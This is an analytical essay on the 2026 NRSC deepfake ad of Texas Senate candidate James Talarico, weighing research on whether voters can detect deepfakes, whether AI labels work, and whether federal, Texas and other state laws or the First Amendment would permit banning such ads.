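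By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were attacking Republicans for using AI, which gave them another reason to avoid deepfakes that they did not have in October 2025. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes them as shunning such ads and presenting them as the mark of a party that doesn't care about the truth. "Shunning" is a little strong for a party with about 26 known AI ads. But a Democratic deepfake of Paxton would have ruined Talarico's promise that humans made his ads, and every new Republican deepfake made that promise more useful to him.

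Democrats did not get closer to the Republican total in the final weeks. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads, according to a post-election figure from the journalism institute Poynter, cited by Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican strategists did not sound ready to stop, saying that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had a lot left to try, Javaid (2026) reported after the party's heavy losses in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

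## Public Citizen's claim that voters cannot tell

Public Citizen, which campaigns for laws on election deepfakes, responded on the day the NRSC posted the ad. In a statement titled *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, its co-president, Robert Weissman, called the video "a disgrace" and told the committee to take it down. He said political deepfakes were "a profound threat to our democracy" because there was "no realistic way for voters to understand" that the footage was fake. He described the AI label as "all but invisible" and said it was more an admission of wrongdoing than an effort at transparency.

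Weissman's argument makes the threat to democracy depend on voters failing to recognise a fake. This is a weakness, since a deepfake can also do harm among people who know it is fake. His statement is also too broad, because it covers all political deepfakes, including the one of Talarico dressed as Julie Andrews and singing about children's genders, which few people needed help to recognise as fake. It works better as a claim about lifelike fakes such as the NRSC's.

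### Recognising the fake

Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, assessed the video for CNN. He told Dale that the face and voice were "very good" and that he could see one flaw, a slight misalignment between the sound and the picture. "I don't think that most people would immediately know it is fake," he wrote. This supports Weissman's claim but is narrower, because it concerns first impressions. Someone who watched the whole ad, with its echoing second voice and its scream, might well have realized it was fake. Farid was also predicting viewers' reactions rather than measuring them. By July he was more pessimistic about detection in general, saying that deepfakes were now evading tools he had created to spot them, according to WFAE's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

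Three experiments published in 2026 measured how well people recognise other AI videos. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026), from Utah Valley University, came closest to ordinary viewing. The researchers told participants only that the study was about how people form opinions after watching short videos. Each person watched one video, real or AI-generated, for or against a fictional housing-assistance measure. The researchers told them only afterwards that the video might have been fake, and asked them to judge whether it was.

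In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) instead asked students whether short clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio were real or fake. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) also had to choose between real and fake.

| Study | Who judged | Task | Correct on fakes | Correct on real videos | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
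| Amacher and colleagues | 632 people in the US | One video; five answers, from "definitely deepfake" to "definitely real", with "unsure" in the middle | 16.4% | About 54%, calculated from the published totals | 40% |
| Shykula and colleagues | An estimated 118 students, mostly from technical universities | Five-second silent clips; real or fake | 52.6% | 76.0% | 50% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 people | Four videos each; real or fake | 72% | 79% | 50% |

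The 16.4% in the Utah study isn't directly comparable with the other two figures, because about a quarter of the participants answered "unsure", which could not count as correct. It is more useful to compare how participants judged real and AI videos. If the groups were about equal in size, participants called roughly 22% of the real videos fake, slightly more than the share of AI videos they identified. Their verdicts therefore had almost nothing to do with whether AI had made the video, and most of them assumed it was real.

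Shykula and colleagues describe their students' detection rate of 52.6% for fake clips as barely above chance, which understates how well the students did. They called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they must have had some ability to tell the two apart. Across both kinds of clip they were right about 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the results varied widely by video generator. The students caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine and only 25.2% of those from one version of a model called LTX 2.3, which worked from a single frame of real footage. That is close to the 24% of real clips they called fake, so they were in effect unable to tell the LTX fakes from real video. Starting from a real image is an obvious way to fake a known politician, though the NRSC may have worked differently.

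The participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* did much better, but they were just as confident about the fakes as about the real videos, so those who were wrong were largely unaware of it. Results depend heavily on the videos researchers choose. *Is this real?*, a paper on how people and machines judge deepfakes, reports accuracy of 58% to 89% in earlier video studies.

"No realistic way" is therefore too strong for people who are looking for fakes, since they usually do better than chance. But it is close to what the Utah team found for people who aren't looking, a group that includes most voters scrolling through their phones.

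### How the ad differed from a laboratory clip

The ad gave viewers clues that the clips in these experiments lacked. Shykula and colleagues rejected any real footage with text in it and cut every clip to five seconds. The NRSC's video ran for 85 seconds and had a logo, an AI label and a narrator announcing a "dramatic reading". It also came from a Republican committee's account, and a viewer who noticed might wonder why a Democrat would film an ad for his opponents. Common Dreams wrote that nothing apart from the label indicated a fabrication, which overlooks the other clues.

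Other differences made the fake harder to recognise. "Dramatic reading" signals a performance, but people do read out their old tweets for laughs, so a viewer could easily think that Talarico had done so. The text of the posts covered the figure's mouth, where a mismatch with the sound would be easiest to see. When someone downloads and reposts a video, the name of the original account can disappear. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites earlier research in which people were worse at spotting fakes on small screens or when they agreed with the content.

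Deepfakes are also harder to spot when their content is plausible. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment in which participants spotted sensational deepfakes more often than mild ones. Only 21% recognized that a clip of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about an opponent's tax plan was fake. The Talarico ad was plausible in some ways. Its setting was ordinary and its posts were real, so a voter who remembered "God is non-binary" from the news had a reason to believe the video. But his delight in reading that line out for a Republican ad was much less plausible.

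In its March article on deepfakes, Reuters reported that strategists and experts thought the ads were effective, then cited a different study, Momeni's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Deepfakes* (2025), published in the *Journal of Creative Communications*. Reuters accurately summarised its conclusion that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that such videos affect their opinions. But Momeni analysed the comments under a single deepfake of Hillary Clinton on Instagram and ran no experiment.

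Comments can show that some people took a fake seriously, but not how many viewers did, because most people who watch a video never comment, and those who do may be joking or arguing. The study also has no comparison group to show what the commenters would have thought of Clinton without the video. It is reasonable evidence that deepfakes fool some people, but poor evidence that campaign ads like the NRSC's work.

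### Noticing the label, believing it and discounting the video

Weissman's complaint about the label is easier to check, since anyone can look at the ad. "All but invisible" is an exaggeration for viewers who search the corner of the screen, but about right for everyone else. Farid, who examines such material for a living, missed the label at first and told Dale that "the average person doom scrolling on X/YouTube is simply not going to notice".

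Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor, was more favourable because she saw the ad as part of a shift towards open use of AI. She suggested that covert use had backfired by making campaigns look dishonest, and she qualified her description of open use with "as long as viewers are told what they're seeing". She and Farid disagree less than it seems, because she was describing a trend and he was judging one label. The NRSC's label does not meet her condition if most viewers never see it.

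Public Citizen's remark that the label is an "admission of wrongdoing" is weaker, because the group itself wants the law to require prominent labels.

A label might not be enough even if everyone noticed it, because viewers would also have to believe it and then disregard what the video showed. At the University of Bristol, the psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky tested those two steps in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official, "John Carter", appear to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Before watching the deepfake, some participants read an explanation of the word and a warning that this particular video had been "identified and flagged" as one.

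The warning helped a good deal. In the second experiment, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1% of those who had read the specific warning. In the influencer experiment, the share fell from 87.5% to 56%. But 47.1% and 56% are still high for videos that the researchers had just told people were fake. When background noise from a slot machine drowned out Carter's confession, only about one person in ten judged him guilty because of the video.

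Disbelief in the warning explains only part of this. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning said they thought the video was a deepfake, and 28 of them still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. Among the influencer's viewers, 15 of the 30 who accepted that the video was fake did the same.

Carter does not exist, and his "confession" was nearly all that participants knew about him, so some may have answered as they did because they assumed he was supposed to be guilty in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Voters, by contrast, can look up a real candidate and may already have an opinion of him.

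Still, other research points the same way. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, an experiment with about 1,000 people, a warning affected whether participants thought a video was fake much more than whether they thought its information was reliable. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, suggested to Walker that this happens because seeing a public figure say something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings about that person, even if they know the footage is synthetic.

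Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that research suggested labels did not prevent false ads from persuading voters. Clark and Lewandowsky's results are consistent with this if "prevent" means stopping the effect completely. But their warning reduced the video's influence considerably, so warnings can help. Their participants read a full sentence about the video before it started. The NRSC gave viewers two faint words in a corner, which probably did far less.

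### Fake footage, "real words"

A viewer could also notice and believe the NRSC's label but still be misled about what Talarico had said, because the label applies to the footage, not the script.

A careful viewer may spot the label in the first few seconds. The narrator promises some of Talarico's "most memorable tweets", and the text of a post appears on the screen as the figure reads it. A viewer who looked up the post would find that it is real, and would naturally conclude that the NRSC used AI to animate Talarico's own statements, which is also how the committee described the ad. The figure then says "So true, so true" in the same voice, with no sign that the source has changed. The viewer might assume that this came from an interview or a reply under the post.

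The label may even make the mistake more likely here. Once viewers know that the face and voice are fake, they may stop asking about the words. The NRSC's insistence on "Talarico's real words" encourages the same mistake, because the claim is true of most of what the figure says.

Some of the invented remarks would mislead few people in this way. "Oh and best for last!" sounds like patter, and hardly anyone would quote it as a Talarico statement. But a viewer who forgot every line could still be misled into thinking Talarico was delighted with all five posts.

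Viewers who sense that something is wrong may not blame the video either. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) analysed answers from 601 people who had seen one of three political deepfakes. When people distrusted the one with a plausible message, they mostly blamed the politician for being insincere. A Texan who found the beaming Talarico unconvincing could likewise have decided that he was a phony, which would have helped the NRSC.

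The recognition experiments can't detect this kind of error, because participants judge only whether a video is real. Someone who answered "fake" about the Talarico ad would count as correct even if they believed he had said every word of it. Weissman's statement has the same gap. He complained that voters would mistake "fake representations" for "real video" but didn't mention the six invented remarks, which would have supported a stronger charge.

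### One misled voter and a distrustful public

A voter who thinks Talarico said "So true, so true" has a false belief about one candidate. This is unfair to him, and it could affect the result of a close race if enough voters believe it. But misleading ads created false beliefs like this long before AI, so deepfakes would have to do more than that to be a "profound threat to our democracy." They might be far more persuasive than older kinds of deception, or they might damage voters' trust in evidence generally.

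Little evidence supports the idea that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025), the source of the Clinton figure, found that deepfakes were about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish study in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced people's willingness to vote for the targeted politicians, but did not consistently work better than plain text. In the Utah experiment, AI speakers shifted opinions on the housing measure about as much as real speakers did. That is worrying if the speaker is invented, but it does not make the fake more persuasive than an ordinary video.

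These results may be getting out of date, since the older experiments used cruder fakes than video generators can now make. They also compare one message with another and so don't account for sharing, which is part of a deepfake's appeal. Even so, they suggest that the NRSC could have misled voters nearly as well by printing "So true, so true" under Talarico's photograph as if it were a quotation. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, goes further, arguing that the focus on AI distracts from more structural threats to democracy, such as voter disenfranchisement and attacks on election integrity.

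Damage to trust is the more serious worry, and it can happen even if no one is fooled. Schiff told Reuters that the spread of such content could further erode voters' trust in institutions. Nate Persily of Stanford made a similar point to Walker, adding that people who see a lot of artificial media may come to care less about what is true. Kreps said constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

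Participants in the two real-or-fake recognition experiments wrongly rejected between 21% and 24% of the real videos. They were looking for fakes, so the rate in daily life is probably lower, and in the Utah study "real" was still by far the most common answer. Most people have not stopped believing video. But a politician who wants to deny a genuine recording would benefit even if only a fifth of the audience doubted it.

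This is the liar's dividend, and it worries Persily more than the risk that people will be duped. His view is nearly the opposite of Weissman's. Twenty years ago, a politician caught on tape could claim that the tape was doctored, but needed some explanation of who had done it and how. Now everyone knows that a campaign can make a convincing fake cheaply, so the denial is plausible without further evidence, and supporters who want to believe it have an excuse to do so.

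Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments come close to testing it, because they also told some participants that a *real* video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, 65.8% of these participants judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 89.7% of those who saw it without a warning. In the influencer experiment, the drop was only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the corresponding difference in average ratings was not statistically significant. The false warnings came from researchers with no stake in the matter, so a politician's own denial would presumably be less convincing, except to the politician's supporters.

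They also tried a general warning, which told people only that deepfakes exist. It made viewers of the real Carter video less sure of his guilt, but no more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. Weissman's claim that voters have "no realistic way" to recognise deepfakes is rather like a general warning, and people who hear it often enough may also become more doubtful about genuine footage.

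### The October recording

Seven months after the NRSC's ad, a dispute arose in the Texas race over whether an audio recording was AI-generated. Talarico made no public appearances between 30 September and 9 October, and his campaign said he had the flu. On 11 October Nick Sortor, a conservative influencer, posted 47 seconds of a phone call on X. He presented it as proof that a mental health facility near Cincinnati, Ohio, the Lindner Center of Hope, had treated Talarico. Talarico's voice is not on the recording.

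Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) includes a transcript in which a man asks, "Ok, so nothing for James Talarico?" A woman who says she is at the center replies that it "looks like he was just discharged this evening". The clip starts partway through the conversation, so listeners don't hear what he asked her earlier or what she was looking up.

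The center said the same day that Talarico had "never received treatment" there. Talarico reposted the statement and added that he had never been to Ohio. His campaign called the story a lie that promoted "a pathetic conspiracy theory" and said he had been at home in Austin. These denials, particularly the center's, are strong evidence against Sortor's claim, but they don't explain the recording. The woman could have been a confused employee, someone taking part in a hoax or an AI voice, and nobody seems to have established which.

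People soon asked about AI anyway. On 15 October Isaac Saul, who runs the political newsletter Tangle, published a discussion titled *Was the Talarico Audio AI?* (Saul, 2026). Two days later, *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't* (Saul, 2026) asked in its introduction whether this was "the AI election deception incident we've been waiting for". *The Viral Talarico Rumor That Fell Apart in Hours* (Saul, 2026) summarised the denials.

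On the known facts, this was not a case of the liar's dividend, in which someone benefits from calling genuine evidence against them fake. The evidence suggests that Talarico was never a patient, and his quoted replies didn't mention AI. If the voice in the recording turns out to be synthetic, the episode would be closer to what Weissman feared, an attempt to deceive voters with a fake, although it ran into trouble within a day.

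It ran into trouble because Sortor had named a real clinic, which could check its records and was willing to comment. Without the clinic's statement, voters would have had only a recording and a candidate's denial, and a lying candidate could have issued the same denial.

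## The call to make such ads illegal

Common Dreams quoted the words "This Should Be Illegal" in its headline on 12 March, the day after the NRSC released the ad, but the article does not say who said them. They may come from a post by the X user micah_erfan, which the article embedded just below its description of the video. Whoever said them was criticizing the law rather than accusing the NRSC of breaking it, and was almost certainly right to assume that the ad was legal.

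Later ads brought similar demands. Common Dreams (2026) reported that after the June ad in which a fake Talarico sings, the tech journalist Taylor Lorenz wanted to make "this type of undisclosed AI political advertising illegal yesterday". That ad had no AI label, so a rule against "undisclosed" AI would have stopped it but might well have allowed the NRSC's ad. Raw Story reported that in August, people who saw the ad with the fake surgeon called for jail time.

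Public Citizen wanted the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces US campaign finance law, to treat deceptive AI content as "fraudulent misrepresentation", which is already an offence. It also wanted Congress to ban deceptive AI in political messages and to require prominent AI labels. Under a label rule, the NRSC could release the same video with larger lettering, while a ban could apply regardless of the lettering.

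No rule in force in March 2026 clearly covered the ad, though two bills in Congress might have.

| Rule or bill | What it targets | Would it have covered the ad? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas deepfake law (2019) | Videos meant to deceive, published within 30 days of an election | Almost certainly not, because of the date |
| Federal law on fraudulent misrepresentation | Candidates who pose as speaking for a rival; anyone who does so to raise money | Probably not, because the NRSC is not a candidate |
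| Rule that Public Citizen proposed in 2023 | Deceptive AI content from candidates or their agents, without a clear label | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Label laws in other states | AI ads without the required label | Only if the label was too small |
| Bans in other states, such as Minnesota's | Deceptive deepfakes meant to influence an election | Quite possibly, in a race in that state |
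| Klobuchar–Hawley–Collins bill | Deceptive AI media in political ads | Probably, unless a court called it parody |
| AI Ads Act | AI content that fraudulently misrepresents a candidate, whoever makes it | Possibly |

### The Texas deepfake law

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) added deepfakes to section 255.004 of the state's Election Code. A person commits an offence by making a deepfake video and causing its publication "within 30 days of an election" to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must be made "with the intent to deceive" and appear to show a real person doing something that did not happen. Dale reported that the maximum penalty is a year in jail.

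The NRSC plainly wanted to hurt Talarico's candidacy, and he never read those posts on camera. Its intent to deceive would be harder to prove, and a jury could reasonably decide either way. Public Citizen said the video "appears intentionally designed to deceive voters", and a prosecutor could point to the faint label and the invented remarks. The NRSC's lawyers could answer that the narrator calls it a "dramatic reading" and that the committee published a transcript with lines for "AI Talarico".

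The date is a much bigger obstacle. Dale took the law to cover the month before an election, and when the ad came out on 11 March, the Republican runoff was 76 days away and the general election almost eight months away. The law's wording doesn't include "before", so someone could argue that the ad was "within 30 days" of an election because it came out eight days after the 3 March primary. This would be a stretch, since the limit makes most sense as protection for people who are about to vote, and courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

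Texas's 2019 law may not cover US Senate races. Common Dreams reported in June that it applies only to state races. The law's wording, "a candidate" and "an election", doesn't settle the question, but the report is plausible because federal campaign finance law overrides many state rules on federal elections. If the report is correct, the NRSC could have released the deepfake just before the November vote without breaking Texas law.

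Talarico had tried to strengthen this law before anyone used a deepfake against him in the Senate race. As a state representative, he filed *H.B. No. 2795* for the 2025 session. It would have removed the 30-day limit, and a Texas Senate bill had the same wording. His bill kept the requirement of intent to deceive. It also created a lesser offence for altered still images, with a clear label as a defence and an exception for cartoons and obvious satire. Neither the defence nor the exception applied to video, so the label on the NRSC's ad would not have been a defence, though it would still have been evidence about the NRSC's intent.

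An earlier proposal, Johnson's *S.B. No. 1044* in 2023, would have widened the window to 90 days. The 90 days before the May runoff included 11 March, though Talarico was not on the runoff ballot.

Common Dreams reports that attempts to remove the 30-day limit and require labels on paid AI content won some support from both parties but failed in the Republican-controlled Legislature. If Talarico's bill had passed, the NRSC would have lost its simplest defence and would have had to rely on its intent or on uncertainty about the law's reach. Talarico's spokesman did not mention the bill in his quoted answers in March, though it would have helped rebut any suggestion that Talarico noticed the problem only when it affected him.

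### Fraudulent misrepresentation

Federal law bans fraudulent misrepresentation in two situations. A candidate, or an agent or organization under the candidate's control, may not pretend to speak for a rival candidate or another party on a matter that damages them. Nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party to raise money. In July 2023, Public Citizen petitioned the FEC for a rule stating that the first ban applies to deliberately deceptive AI content.

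The FEC received more than 2,000 comments and took 14 months to decide. On 19 September 2024 it refused to write a rule by 3 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (Torchinsky and Roberts, 2024), an article for a trade association of political consultants. The FEC wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) that it refused because the law was already "technology neutral" and so applied to AI as it did to any other means of fraud.

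The commissioners instead voted 5 to 1 to adopt guidance, the FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024). Under it, a deepfake can be fraudulent in the same way as a forged signature. The test is whether someone "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate or party. The guidance does not bind the commission or anyone else.

Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), two of the commissioners who supported the interpretive rule, called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. When the draft came out, Weissman criticized it in Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, arguing that the commission's existing authority over fraud fitted deepfakes exactly and that the commission was preparing to "punt on a simple request".

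The Talarico ad probably falls outside this law. The NRSC is a party committee, not a candidate, and its support for Cornyn did not put it under his control. The ban on fraudulent fundraising applies to everyone, but the ad's transcript contains no request for money. The NRSC page with the transcript has a sign-up form, but it is under the committee's own name.

Even a sponsor that the law does cover could argue that it had not posed as acting for Talarico, since the ad has the NRSC's logo in the corner and a narrator introduces the reading. Public Citizen could reply that making a lifelike Talarico say "So true, so true" is a very clear case of pretending to speak for someone. In ordinary English it is, but the FEC's test concerns whom the sponsor claims to represent, and the NRSC did not claim to represent Talarico.

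Public Citizen's proposed rule would also have left out party committees acting on their own, because it applied to "candidates or their agents". It exempted content with a "clear and conspicuous" AI label. The NRSC's faint lettering would probably not have qualified, but that would have mattered only if the rule covered the committee.

The FEC could not issue rules or enforce the law in March 2026. It needs at least four of six commissioners to do either (Garrett, Congressional Research Service, 2025), and it had been short of that number since the spring of 2025. "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four," its chair, Broussard, wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* in April 2026. By October it had two, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026).

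A month after the election, the commission still could not meet to examine complaints. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that the gap had lasted 19 months, the longest in half a century, and that dozens of complaints would probably be dismissed. Garrett notes that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. But a department under President Trump was unlikely to test a new legal theory against his own party's Senate committee.

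### Labels in some states, bans in others

By late March 2026, 28 states had passed laws on AI in political ads, Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Reuters. Most require an AI label rather than banning deepfakes. Other states' laws would not normally govern a Texas race, but Congress could use either the labeling laws or the bans as a model for a federal law.

A law requiring AI labels would have changed the ad only slightly, because the NRSC already showed a label for almost the whole video. The ad would have met a requirement to show the words "AI generated" somewhere on the screen. A stricter law could have required text large and legible enough for viewers to notice, but neither law would have made the NRSC mark the lines it had invented.

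Minnesota's ban is a closer match. The 2023 law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute materially deceptive deepfakes meant to influence an election, according to *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, an aiforlawyers newsletter article about a challenge to the law. If the NRSC had made the same ad about a Minnesota candidate shortly before an election, it could hardly have denied knowing the video was fake or wanting to affect the result. The dispute would have been over whether the ad was "materially deceptive". The invented remarks would have counted against the committee, though the scream and echoing voice would have helped its defence.

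Neither approach necessarily covers reposts. Reuters notes that many state laws apply only to campaigns, so a supporter who cropped out the label and reposted the video might face no penalty.

### Two bills in Congress

Amy Klobuchar's bill, which the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Susan Collins co-sponsored, would ban deceptive AI media in political ads. Hawley told NOTUS in October 2025 that the NRSC's deepfake of Schumer was "kind of on the border", and that it would depend on whether the ad counted as parody. The Talarico ad is a stronger case for the bill because it includes invented remarks, and the NRSC would have struggled to defend it as parody because it insisted the ad used "Talarico's real words".

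Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, took a different approach in the AI Ads Act, which they reintroduced on 27 July 2026 with Public Citizen among its supporters. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), the bill would expand the law on fraudulent misrepresentation to cover AI content and "all persons", not only candidates and those they control. That would close the gap that protects the NRSC. The bill would also drop the requirement that the misrepresentation be damaging, but this would make no difference to an attack ad.

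It is less clear what would count as misrepresentation. Schiff said he was concerned about AI ads that use candidates' likenesses or voices "to misrepresent their positions", which fits the invented remarks well. But his office's summary refers to people "purporting to act on behalf of candidates". If courts read that phrase as narrowly as the FEC's guidance suggests, an ad with the NRSC's logo might still be legal. Enforcement would also depend largely on the FEC having enough members to vote.

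### Conservative critics and the bills' prospects

Some conservatives also disliked AI attack ads, though their quoted objections were to videos other than the NRSC's March ad. After the singing ad in June, Frank DeVito, senior counsel at the right-wing Napa Legal Institute, said that "James Talarico is awful" but that using AI to show an opponent saying or doing something he had not said or done was "not good". Others on the right were delighted, and Common Dreams quoted opponents of Talarico who boasted that they would win the midterms by "programming boomers with AI brainrot ads".

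After the Schumer video, Republican senators had told NOTUS much the same as DeVito. Hawley warned that "if we don't have limits, all of it's gonna be fake". Collins thought AI in campaigns was a bad idea "unless it is prominently identified". Kevin Cramer of North Dakota hoped it would not become fair game, but did not object to a video that was clearly fake and meant to be funny.

DeVito's quoted remarks express only disapproval, and Cramer did not call for a law. Still, the Talarico ad falls well short of the senators' standards. Its label was not prominent, and its lifelike figure was far from the obvious joke that Cramer would accept. Texas Republicans had earlier gone further than any of them by backing the 2019 law, which threatens people with jail. It passed the state House 141 to 3 and the state Senate unanimously, with Republicans in the majority in both. Voting for it was easier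 then, because the danger was hypothetical and their party had not yet become the main user of such ads.

Neither federal bill became law before the election. Unless the outgoing Congress passes them in its last weeks, both will lapse in January 2027 and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills will have a better chance then, because Democrats won both houses in November. Axios reported in June that the party wanted to require disclosure of AI in campaign ads if it regained control of Congress. Talarico, who has sponsored a deepfake bill himself, will be one of the senators who vote.

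Democrats will still need some Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto the result. He has reason to, since his own accounts and the White House's have posted AI fakes of opponents. A label requirement is more likely to pass than a ban because Republicans would have to concede less. Klobuchar called it the minimum, and Collins mostly objects to ads that lack a prominent label.

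### The free-speech objection

The main argument against a ban is that the First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects political speech, including mockery and even many deliberate falsehoods. An official who could punish a misleading video could also punish a joke, and people might stop making jokes for fear of a lawsuit.

A federal court in California accepted most of this argument in 2025. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan", had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody campaign ad. He, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, challenged a state law called AB 2839. The law covered realistic fakes of candidates that were "reasonably likely" to harm their reputations or electoral prospects, and let anyone who received one sue. Judge John Mendez ruled for them on 29 August in the US District Court for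 the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

Mendez agreed that political deepfakes put election integrity at risk and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law restricted speech because of its content, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. That test also required the state to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means of protecting elections.

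In his view, AB 2839 failed partly because it punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that could help one. It also let people who had suffered no harm themselves sue, even though defamation and privacy law already gave the person in the video a remedy. California had not shown that fact-checking, public education or replies from the candidate would not be enough.

The case centred on parody. California argued that the law covered only videos that passed as authentic and exempted satire. Mendez answered that ordinary people had mistaken the humorists' videos for real ones, so the law covered them. He also wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke", and the exemption required one so large that it would often fill the screen.

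He also found the law too vague. When he asked whether it covered the Harris video that started the case, California's lawyer would not take a position. He gave the example of a satirical AI video of a candidate calling for open borders. The video might offend some voters and please the candidate's base, so nobody could say in advance whether it was "likely" to do harm.

The NRSC could use much of this reasoning. Its ad is political speech about a candidate's published views, and the scream and the echoing voice are recognisably comic. The point about vagueness would help it less, because a Republican committee's intent to harm the Democratic nominee is obvious. The NRSC's position also differs from that of a comedian who fears a lawsuit from a stranger, since the obvious person to sue would be Talarico himself.

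The ruling comes from one trial judge, and his order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the three named challengers but no one else. Earlier that month, Mendez had struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required social media platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). By August 2026, California lawmakers were trying again to regulate AI in campaigns, according to the Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026).

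Minnesota's ban has so far survived a lawsuit by Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. She asked for an order suspending the law while the case continued, but on 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court refused because she had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The refusal did not depend on whether the ban is constitutional.

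X, Elon Musk's social media company, brought a separate challenge. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains that a judge put its constitutional claims on hold until the other case was resolved. X also argued that the ban was overridden by Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. In December 2025 the judge rejected that claim without deciding whether it was correct. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that X had not shown it was likely to break the law, since it did not distribute deepfakes to influence elections. These rulings leave Minnesota free to enforce its ban, but they give other states little assurance that courts would uphold a similar one.

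Texas's law could be vulnerable too. In 2023 a state appeals court held a neighbouring part of section 255.004 unconstitutional, according to the National Law Review (2024). The deepfake provision is narrower than AB 2839 in that prosecutors must prove intent to deceive. But Mendez pointed out that even knowing falsehoods can be protected speech under a 2012 Supreme Court decision, so the intent requirement might not be enough to make the provision constitutional.

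### How advocates can answer

Advocates reply that a realistic fake is closer to fraud than to opinion, and that the First Amendment has never protected fraud. For this reason, Public Citizen cited a fraud law when it went to the FEC, and Schiff and Khanna built their bill on the same law. The fraud law is a better foundation than AB 2839's, but it does not remove the difficulty. Mendez noted that fraud normally requires someone to rely on a falsehood or suffer an actual injury. A voter who believes Talarico said "So true, so true" has relied on a falsehood in some sense, but it would be hard to prove what the voter lost.

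Supporters of a ban also argue that corrections arrive too late. California's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to counteract. The humorists' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. The Talarico ad gives some support to both arguments. CNN and others identified it as a deepfake within days, but people who saw only the ad would have missed those reports.

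Mendez suggested several narrower laws that might survive. One would cover only false statements about when, where or how to vote, and another only falsehoods that actually interfere with voters or intimidate them. Neither would apply to the Talarico ad. He also suggested letting only candidates sue, and only over unprotected false speech that actually harmed them. That law would come closer to covering the ad, and could leave the NRSC free to quote the five posts while making it liable for the six invented remarks.

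Talarico would still have had trouble winning a defamation suit. A made-up quotation can be defamatory in US law if it materially changes what the person said, and the NRSC knew which lines it had made up. But he would have needed to show that the invented remarks damaged his reputation beyond what the real posts had done, and a line like "Oh and best for last!" would hardly damage anyone's reputation. The NRSC could also have defended "So true, so true" by citing his statement to the New York Times that he still held the principles behind the posts. A court might well have ruled only after the election.

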